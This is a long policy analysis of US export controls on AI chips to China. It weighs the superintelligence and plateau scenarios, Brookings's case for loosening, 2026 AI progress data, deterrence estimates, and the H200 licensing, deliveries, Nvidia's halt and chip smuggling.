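| **Superintelligence is achievable** | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them | Controls may buy time, but are "essentially useless" if China has its own chips |
| **AI progress levels off** | Controls remain valuable for slowing China, but should not hinder the spread of American AI abroad | Controls bring less benefit and in extreme cases backfire |

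Sullivan and Feldman don't claim to know which world is real. They advise the government to plan for the one it thinks most likely and to hedge against those where the United States has the most to lose, such as the world in the table's upper left. By that reasoning, an official who thinks superintelligence is unlikely may still have good reason to restrict chip sales.

They also recommend asking which policies the government could reverse if it turned out to be wrong. Both sides can claim to be the cautious one by this test. Washington can stop further sales but can't take back chips already sold. If it bans sales and later lifts the ban, Chinese customers may have already rewritten their software for Huawei's chips and may not want to return.

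McGuire's argument depends even less on superintelligence. He told Mallaby that some people in the Biden White House were certain that more compute would keep producing better AI, while others, probably including himself, thought it a strong possibility. All of them thought the controls were worth having either way. They wanted to stay as far ahead of China as possible in a technology with many military uses, and they did not base the policy on a moment when AI begins to improve itself and one country wins.

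### The Brookings reply

Brookings published its reply, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, on February 26, 2026. It accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were imminent and required chips that only the United States had. In that case, delaying China by a few years would have been enough to give American companies a permanent advantage. Brookings sees this reasoning behind the 2022 and 2023 controls and the AI Diffusion Rule.

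It then claims that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall". In this view, more data and compute were producing only modest gains on some benchmarks, and future progress would come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Models had become commodities that differed mainly in price and ease of use. If so, the strictest controls no longer had much purpose. They would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to improving Chinese chips. The controls also weren't working well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had produced strong models, and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, had built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

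Brookings's conclusion depends on catching up being easy as well as on the absence of superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman, whose framework Brookings uses, think controls remain valuable in a world without superintelligence if catching up is hard. Brookings's evidence that catching up is easy is the Chinese models, so its argument depends more on its claim about those models than the commentary's title suggests.

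Claude Code is also an awkward example of a turn to applications. A coding tool can take on longer jobs mainly because its model has become better at programming, so Claude Code's success was equally evidence of progress in models.

### AI progress since February 2026

The claim of a plateau was already doubtful when Brookings made it. City Journal, a policy magazine, had cited a trend in which the length of tasks AI could perform on its own doubled every four to seven months. Contrary to Brookings, it concluded that the hardware running chatbots would soon run highly autonomous AI, making each chip far more valuable.

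METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures this trend by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours. The later figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the two are hard to compare exactly, but they imply a doubling every 4.2 months on average. That is at the fast end of the range City Journal gave, and the latest pace is faster.

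The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also shows no sign that progress has stalled. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026". The previous high was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was only about two months old. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

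Brookings had also seen "no dramatic breakthroughs", the claim that later events contradicted most. djbinder's "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a count published on LessWrong in December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

So AI progress did not stall. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how its developers achieved it, so they can't show whether more compute was the main cause. Brookings could make the narrower claim that simply making models larger was no longer worthwhile, and that better training methods explain the gains. This wouldn't help its case much, because reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning also use large amounts of compute, and a developer that relies on them still needs chips.

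It's also unclear how near superintelligence is. In October 2026, in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", Epoch AI described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, the better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. An AI that improves itself without human help would have to do much better. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who expect rapid improvement to continue, argued in November 2026 in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. So the condition in the Brookings title, that superintelligence isn't imminent, may still be true, even though Brookings's main reason for it has turned out to be false.

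Faster progress makes a delay more important. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can, compared with more than half as long if the doubling takes seven months. Both figures assume that the follower is on the same curve, just later. Mallaby doubted that a lag of three to six months matters, since companies and armies take longer than that to put a new model to use. McGuire granted that China might be quicker at this, but thought that no such advantage could make up for a lag of 18 to 24 months. Their disagreement is partly about the future, because McGuire expected the controls to widen the gap and Mallaby saw little sign that they had.

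### Chinese substitution

The Brookings case has held up best on Chinese chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* similarly argues that China is responding to the controls with a national effort to do without Western chip technology. Huawei is the standard example. The first Trump administration cut it off from American technology in 2019, and in September 2023 Huawei announced a phone with an advanced processor made in China. In June 2026 Brookings added that DeepSeek had optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips.

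Brookings also offered a precedent from the payments industry. In the early 2000s China refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of the Chinese company UnionPay. Merchants put up with worse service while UnionPay improved. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 and promised to open the market, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024, when UnionPay no longer needed protection. If Beijing treats chips the same way, it will accept weaker AI for some years in exchange for its own chip industry.

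McGuire's numbers are compatible with this because they cover 2025 to 2027, when Huawei can make only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Brookings points to Huawei's hope of matching TSMC's most advanced technology by 2031. Mallaby, who had visited Huawei, asked McGuire whether the company could make up for weaker chips by putting more of them in a data center. McGuire agreed that this works in principle but said Huawei couldn't make enough chips.

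The controls could therefore work for several years and then fail, perhaps sooner because they pushed China to replace American chips. Whether denial makes sense then depends on when AI becomes decisive. If the crucial years are before about 2030, the early delay is worth more. If they come later, the United States may have given up sales and helped create a strong competitor in exchange for a temporary lead. Brookings could make a better argument on this basis, since it would have to assume only that superintelligence is some way off, not that AI progress has stalled.

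Brookings is also right that American companies have lost the Chinese market, but this is a weaker argument for its recommendation. Nvidia once had around 70 percent of that market, and Huang now puts its share at practically zero, according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market*. By June, Brookings itself thought that Beijing would keep American chips out whatever Washington allowed, because the H20 had taught Beijing that the United States might withdraw permission at any time. If so, loosening the controls can't win the market back. Most of the commercial damage has already happened, and keeping the controls costs American companies much less than it would have in 2022.

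### The price of denial for nonproliferation

Mallaby raised an objection that bears directly on the Strategy. He had supported the controls in 2022 but came to think that Washington had overlooked their drawbacks. In his view, the government had to choose whether to worry mainly about China having powerful AI or mainly about terrorists and rogue states having it, because China would not help control the spread of AI while the United States was withholding chips from it. He thought an American offer to manage the spread together might have brought China into an alliance against terrorists and rogue states getting powerful AI.

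This argument essentially uses the Strategy's nonproliferation aim against compute denial. Hendrycks had expected China to help keep chips from rogue actors because doing so would be in its own interest. If Mallaby is right, that interest isn't enough to secure its cooperation when the American agency that tracks the chips also blocks their sale to China.

McGuire answered that Biden's officials had considered such an approach and rejected it. They thought it would be much riskier for the two countries to manage AI jointly than for the United States to have a large lead, and they believed the United States could achieve that lead. They also doubted that China would negotiate in good faith. According to McGuire, Chinese officials see arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

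However, McGuire's own example suggests that the choice was less stark than either man made it sound. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, because both governments feared theft, even as it tried to outcompete the Soviet Union in almost everything else. But the Soviet Union didn't depend on American suppliers for its warheads, so it had less reason than China has to see a safeguard as a means of control. Beijing's reaction to the supposed back door in the H20 suggests that it may see safeguards on chips that way.

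### The stability test

The stability test asks whether a sale makes a bid for AI dominance, or an attack to prevent one, more likely. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, provides some numbers to start from. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, divides the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates how likely each one is. For simplicity he supposes that the United States leads and that China considers sabotage:

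- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives his estimate of about a 25 percent chance that deterrence of this kind will slow AI development. The same probabilities imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks at all, and a 17 percent chance of the worst outcome for stability, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4).

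Chips affect the first two steps. Delaney writes that the deciding factor is the gap in capabilities, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. He also lists confidence in catching up as a reason for China to refrain from sabotage. But he adds that a shortage of compute might leave China uncompetitive even if it stole the American models. So compute denial, when it works, removes one of China's reasons for restraint. If, for example, a steady supply of chips lowered the first probability from 70 to 50 percent and changed nothing else, the chance of an attack would fall from 42 to 30 percent.

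Delaney doesn't apply this reasoning to chip sales, but it is close to a published version of the argument that denial is destabilizing. Conflict could also start over Taiwan. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the researcher Lennart Heim and the historian Chris Miller discussed whether cutting off chips makes a Chinese invasion more likely. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

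The opposite danger is that China uses the chips for its own attempt at superintelligence. CSIS considers it possible, perhaps even likely, that without the export controls the first cluster of a million chips would have been in China. McGuire calculated that if four Chinese companies shared three million H200s equally, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025. That was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Neither source mentions MAIM, but the United States would then have to deter a project on that scale.

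The actual rule would have allowed much less. If Nvidia had sold the full quota of about 900,000 H200s and four companies had shared it equally, each would have had about 225,000, somewhat fewer than in Colossus. They could have pooled their chips in one very large data center, but a single site would have been easier to sabotage. American companies were already building larger data centers with better chips. The sale would have narrowed the gap without closing it, so the H200 approval probably does better on stability than on relative power.

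That result deserves little weight because it depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share this skepticism have little reason to attack over a chip shortage, so denial would be safer than the argument implies. More compute would still help them if they later changed their minds.

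Deterrence might also fail to protect the United States if chip sales make a Chinese bid for superintelligence feasible. Delaney says the same logic applies with the roles reversed, but he does not estimate the odds that American threats would slow a Chinese project. If those odds were no higher than the 25 percent he gives for Chinese threats slowing an American project, the United States would have good reason to limit China's chips as well.

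### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have said since

Schmidt has said more about keeping chips from China than his two coauthors on the Strategy. In September 2025 he credited the restrictions with slowing China's pursuit of human-level AI, according to Longport's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*. By May 2026 he was less confident. At an AI conference in Washington, he said that he and others in government had worked very hard to limit the flow of AI chips to China, and that the policy had seemed to work but had begun to fail, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

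Schmidt's reason was that Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's chips, by using software to work around its limits. A year earlier he had estimated that China was one to two years behind. Now he thought the gap was less than six months. This supports Mallaby's view of the controls more than McGuire's, but it isn't an argument for selling chips. If the controls have begun to fail, the US could also try to enforce them better. Schmidt does not appear to have commented publicly on the H200 approval.

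His remarks also show that at least one of the Strategy's authors favored compute denial against China, though the paper never explicitly called for it. Hendrycks and Schmidt took a more guarded position in their Time essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. It calls for stronger export controls and monitoring to keep compute from "dangerous people", the same group the Strategy's nonproliferation chapter covers, and relies mainly on deterrence for rival states.

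Hendrycks has made no known public statement of his own on the H20 or H200 decisions, though the Center for AI Safety Action Fund opposed selling chips to adversaries. He co-writes the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, whose twelve issues from June to November 2026 have one headline about the start of a US-China dialogue on AI but none about chip sales to China. Wang has made no known public statement on chip sales to China since March 2025.

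Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote a response to critics of MAIM, which Delaney draws on. But there is no known revision of the Strategy after the April 14, 2025 version.

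## Licenses and deliveries in 2026, and the end of H200 sales

While this dispute went on, few H200s reached China. A chip needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to enter a data center on the mainland, and the two disagreed widely on how many to allow. The US Commerce Department approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. By late October, Chinese companies had probably received about a tenth as many. Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

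### The licenses

Nvidia told investors on February 25, 2026 that it had a license for a small number of H200s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). The chips had to pass inspection in the United States, and the 25 percent duty applied. It was unclear whether Beijing would let them in, and Nvidia left China out of its data-center sales forecast.

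Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that none of the chips had gone to China. On May 5, Senator Chris Coons asked him for clearer answers, including how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had shipped, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). On May 14, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, among them Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000, either from Nvidia or through intermediaries such as Lenovo and Foxconn, according to Trivium China's *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s* (2026).

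The full count became public only on November 19, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish license records. The act requires the Commerce Department to give license information to the leaders of the responsible committees in Congress when they ask for it. Kessler, who runs BIS, had said in July that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications. According to the committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which has the BIS documents attached, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number of approved chips as 879,868.

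BIS had therefore approved about one chip in four, but it did not necessarily refuse the rest. Some applications may still have been pending, and two suppliers may have applied to serve the same customer. The total includes AMD's chips as well as H200s, and the records begin in December 2025, a month before the H200 rule, so some of the chips may be weaker ones such as AMD's MI308.

If most of them were H200s, though, BIS had licensed nearly as many by May as Khawam thought the 50 percent cap would allow. In that case, the administration was ready to let China have roughly as many as its own rule permitted, rather than approving the H200 in principle and then rationing it.

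Tencent and its subsidiaries got the largest known allowance, 150,000 chips, and Alibaba got 75,000. The approved buyers also included the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr notes that some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The approvals did not break the January rule, because being on the list does not disqualify a buyer. But they show how narrow the rule's bar on military users is, since the Commerce Department was licensing companies that the Defense Department considered part of China's military industry.

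BIS kept approving buyers after May. In July, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get permission to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, so the total by autumn was probably higher than 879,868.

### Pressure on BIS staff

On the day Mast published the records, news spread of a dispute inside BIS over its handling of the applications. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in The Next Web's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

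Stanciuc's article includes no reply from Kessler or BIS, and The Next Web had not verified the account. In July, before these accusations, Kessler defended the department's record on export controls in general.

The instruction to work faster may have been a reasonable response to a backlog. Bloomberg had reported in the spring on a bureaucratic bottleneck in Trump's push to export AI chips. The other departments' objections are harder to explain away, since a department that dissents can appeal. If Kessler's instructions cut that process short, the "case-by-case review" in the January rule was weaker than it looked. If the departments chose not to appeal, he was acting within his authority. The public accounts don't settle which happened.

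### Kessler's testimony in July

The licenses led to few deliveries. Kessler told Mast's committee on July 14, "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. He said shipments had begun, but "very few". He also called the quantity "trivial", as Quaggin (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, which matters for a later report about chips stored in Hong Kong.

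The license records support him. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But they run only to May, so they can't show what happened later.

Kessler offered the low number as reassurance, and it accurately described China's compute in July. But it is weak evidence of the administration's restraint, because BIS had already approved hundreds of thousands of chips and could not have known that so few would ship. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained more broadly that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip with China. He said the department had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

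Reuters had reported in June that DeepSeek was one of the companies the department had held off on listing. Listed companies need a license for American goods and will probably not get one. That same summer, Chinese officials reportedly told DeepSeek it could get permission to buy some H200s. It is not publicly known whether the US government had licensed DeepSeek to buy them.

### Why Beijing held purchases back

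Each H200 purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. The commission approved almost none in the first half of the year.

Chinese companies themselves still wanted American chips. By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These were orders rather than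 deliveries.

Beijing's main reason was to avoid depending on American technology. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get limited quantities of H200s for training AI models. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of what Washington had licensed by May. For inference, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

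This division makes technical sense because the H200's main advantage is in training, while inference is easier to spread over many weaker chips. AsiaOne reports that Chinese alternatives could not yet match the H200's capabilities. Reserving it for training could fill the largest gap in China's own supply and still leave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a big protected market.

Security was another concern, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 about a possible back door in the H20, and the H200, unlike the H20, had to be inspected in the United States.

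A third possibility is that Beijing was bargaining. When it kept out the H20 in 2025, some experts thought it was holding out for better chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, an online essay. The US approval of the H200 a few months later fits that explanation. But Beijing then held back the H200 too, which fits the self-reliance explanation better, unless it was already holding out for Blackwell chips. Beijing could have had both motives, since a government willing to do without a product is in a good position to bargain over it.

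### The first deliveries

In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. A cluster of that size would need about 290 days to train a large model, under the same assumptions as before (10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of listed speed).

As an unusual condition of the approvals, Beijing wanted most of each company's American-licensed allowance to stay outside the mainland, and regulators directed buyers toward Hong Kong. The Financial Times put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, while Reuters had reported 75,000. The 10,000 chips delivered were a small part of either number.

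Beijing probably wanted to keep the chips from displacing Chinese ones in mainland data centers while still giving its companies some use of them. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or cooling. Ten companies with full allowances would need up to 700 megawatts, so in practice the condition worked much like a refusal.

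US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. An H200 there has, in practice, already left American jurisdiction, whether or not Beijing lets it cross to the mainland. Whether chips were in Hong Kong or on the mainland therefore mattered a great deal for how much compute Chinese companies could use in 2026, but hardly at all for custody.

### How many chips Nvidia sold

In late August, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $108 billion for its third quarter, assuming no data-center computing sales to China. But it sold $2.4 billion of "licensed Hopper data center products" there in the quarter, which ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story.

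Revenue from these licensed sales was 40 times what Nvidia earned from H20s under the August 2025 licenses, but only about half of what it had earned from H20s in the quarter when the Trump administration stopped their sale. Because Nvidia had also grown, the licensed sales were about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter, compared with about a tenth for the H20 in early 2025. If importers declared the chips at the full selling price, the 25 percent tariff on them came to $600 million.

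Nvidia did not publish the number of chips or their price. At $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion is 80,000 chips. The estimate is sensitive to the price:

| Assumed price per H200 | Implied number of chips |
| --- | --- |
| $25,000 | 96,000 |
| $30,000 | 80,000 |
| $40,000 | 60,000 |
| $65,000 | 37,000 |

The last row is close to a retail price in China. In October, a university purchase listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). A buyer of two scarce chips pays far more per chip than ByteDance would pay Nvidia for 10,000, so the number sold is very likely above 37,000. It could be somewhat below 80,000 even at $30,000 per chip, because "data center products" may include whole circuit boards and other equipment. The H20 is also a Hopper chip that needs a license, and if some of the sales were H20s at around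 $12,000 each, the number of chips would be higher and their total speed lower. Given Beijing's hostility to the H20, these were probably a small part of the sales.

The estimate fits the other reports fairly well. Reuters reported in November that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. If "several" means five to eight, that is about 50,000 to 80,000 chips. Kessler's testimony doesn't conflict with the estimate, because he spoke before the quarter began and before the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent.

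Chinese companies probably bought between 50,000 and 100,000 H200s from Nvidia in the quarter. If they bought 80,000, near the middle of that range, the chips had about a third of the combined computing power of the 1.5 million H20s that China had bought by April 2025, and only about 6 percent of their combined memory bandwidth. The purchases added meaningfully to China's training capacity, but were about a tenth of what BIS had approved.

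### The stockpile in Hong Kong

In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. This is the largest reported count and the hardest to reconcile with the others. The table compares the main counts.

| What the number counts | Chips | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that companies asked to sell to China | 3.4 million | Records released in November |
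| Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November |
| H200s that Beijing might let companies buy | Fewer than 200,000 | July |
| H200s implied by Nvidia's sales, at $30,000 each | About 80,000 | Quarter to October 25 |
| H200s reportedly delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | About 20,000 | August |

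At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips are worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Most of them must therefore have been Nvidia's own unsold stock. This fits an August report in the Financial Times that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built mostly for Chinese customers.

A large unsold stock seems well established, but the claim that all of it was in Hong Kong is more doubtful. Chips can legally reach Hong Kong only with a US license, and the January rule eased the review only for chips that came through the United States, where the tariff applied. On 600,000 chips declared at $30,000 each, the duty would have been $4.5 billion, nearly twice what Nvidia earned from its licensed sales in the quarter. A company would be unlikely to pay that before Beijing had agreed to let the chips in. If Kessler was right in July that Hong Kong had received very few,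 nearly all of them must also have arrived in less than four months. Perhaps importers declared a much lower value, or some of the chips were elsewhere in Asia.

If the chips were there, they were a problem for compute security. The January rule does not require anyone to report where chips are after delivery, and three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had already reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Mainland buyers were paying perhaps twice Nvidia's price, which created a considerable incentive to smuggle in more. One percent of the reported stock would be 6,000 chips. Beijing's import limits reduced the amount of compute China gained, but they also made smuggling more profitable.

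### Nvidia stops shipping

Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 approval, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November. Allegations about his personal relationships had raised questions about the company's dealings with China. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. On her first earnings call in that role, on November 17, she told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume.

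Nvidia again assumed no data-center computing revenue from China in its forecast of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company had made the same assumption in August and then sold $2.4 billion of chips, so the forecast alone would have meant little. But Kress also said for the first time that shipments had ended. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

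The change of leadership at Nvidia fits the timing of the halt better than Beijing's restrictions do. Those restrictions had been in place all year, and by the autumn they had loosened enough for Nvidia to make its largest sales to China since the H20 ban. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that, on the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. The board also ruled out Huang's return, according to Duffy and Towfighi's *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call* (2026).

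Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The federal government was also investigating a major Nvidia customer over smuggling, and a new export rule had come out the day before the call. The board could easily have decided that 2 percent of revenue was not worth the legal and political risk, but this is an inference from the timing, since nobody at the company has publicly given a reason.

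Stopping H200 sales was also cheaper for Nvidia than stopping H20 sales had been, because American companies use the H200 too. Nvidia may struggle to sell 600,000 of an older chip, but it has other possible buyers.

The halt further weakened the argument that sales would make Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Supply had now stopped twice, first with the H20 ban and then while Nvidia still had permission to sell the H200. A Chinese company that had planned its data centers around either chip would have had those plans disrupted.

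### Whether the permission still stands

Nvidia made this decision itself. Betz (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, that the company stopped shipping despite US export approval. BIS has not announced that it is withdrawing the H200 licenses or the January policy behind them. The defense package before Congress would also leave such sales subject to licenses. AMD's licenses don't depend on Nvidia's decision.

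The administration was not united on chip sales to China. In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Caputo and Curi (2026) cite sources who said that Trump had approved new curbs on these sales three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. BIS can revoke a license without notice. But unless it does or Congress changes the law, a future Nvidia chief executive could resume H200 shipments under the existing policy, and Beijing would again decide how many chips entered China.

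## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Licensed sales supply only a small part of the American compute that Chinese companies use. These companies also use chips smuggled into China and rent chips in data centers abroad. Erich Grunewald (2026) estimates in his newsletter post *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The custody test is whether officials know where each chip is and whether it is out of reach of rogue actors. Smuggled chips fail this test almost by definition, while rented chips can do fairly well because they usually sit in a data center with a known owner.

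### How many chips smugglers bring in

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because the people involved hide what they do. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip production, has a much higher figure. Its November article *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20. The number of chips depends on how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a figure of up to 1.5 million, which implies 1,000 watts per chip. If the estimate also covers cooling and the rest of the server,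 an H200 needs roughly 1,400 watts and a Blackwell chip roughly 2,000, so the total would be between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. Even the low end is about nine times the 80,000 or so H200s that Nvidia probably sold to China under license in its best quarter of 2026.

SemiAnalysis gets its estimate by comparing the chips that leave the factories with those it can find in data centers outside China. Most of the underlying data is private, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives some trade statistics in support. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, only the Chinese figures show it as trade between Taiwan and China.

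That gap doesn't prove smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much. Legal H20s are an unlikely explanation, since eight of them cost only about $96,000.

They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, which would use 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The public statistics for 2026 therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. Chips from earlier years would add to this. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest flow goes through the United States, but they published no figures for it. It seems fairly safe to conclude that smugglers have brought in hundreds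 of thousands of chips. Estimates of a million or more depend on data that outsiders can't check.

The average value of these servers rose sharply in 2026, the first year when Chinese companies could buy H200s legally. One argument for licensed sales is that they draw buyers away from smugglers and so improve custody. The rise is a bad sign for that argument, but 2026 was not a fair test because Beijing let in so few H200s.

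### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump approved the H200, the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a smuggling network in Operation Gatekeeper. A Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty, and agents had arrested two other men. According to prosecutors, the network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, partly by falsely describing the goods and their destinations. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than one percent of the lowest number that fits the SemiAnalysis estimate.

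The two announcements that day contradict each other if the goal is to deny China compute, since the government was prosecuting people for sending China a chip that the president had just agreed to sell there. But they are consistent under the custody test, because the smugglers had put the chips where officials could not account for them, and a license would at least have recorded the buyer.

The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Grunewald cites reports that it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That is almost twice the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in its best quarter of 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, though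 this may include servers that never arrived. The rentals themselves were legal, but American officials suspect that Megaspeed also diverted some of the chips to China.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. According to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations connected to server purchases.

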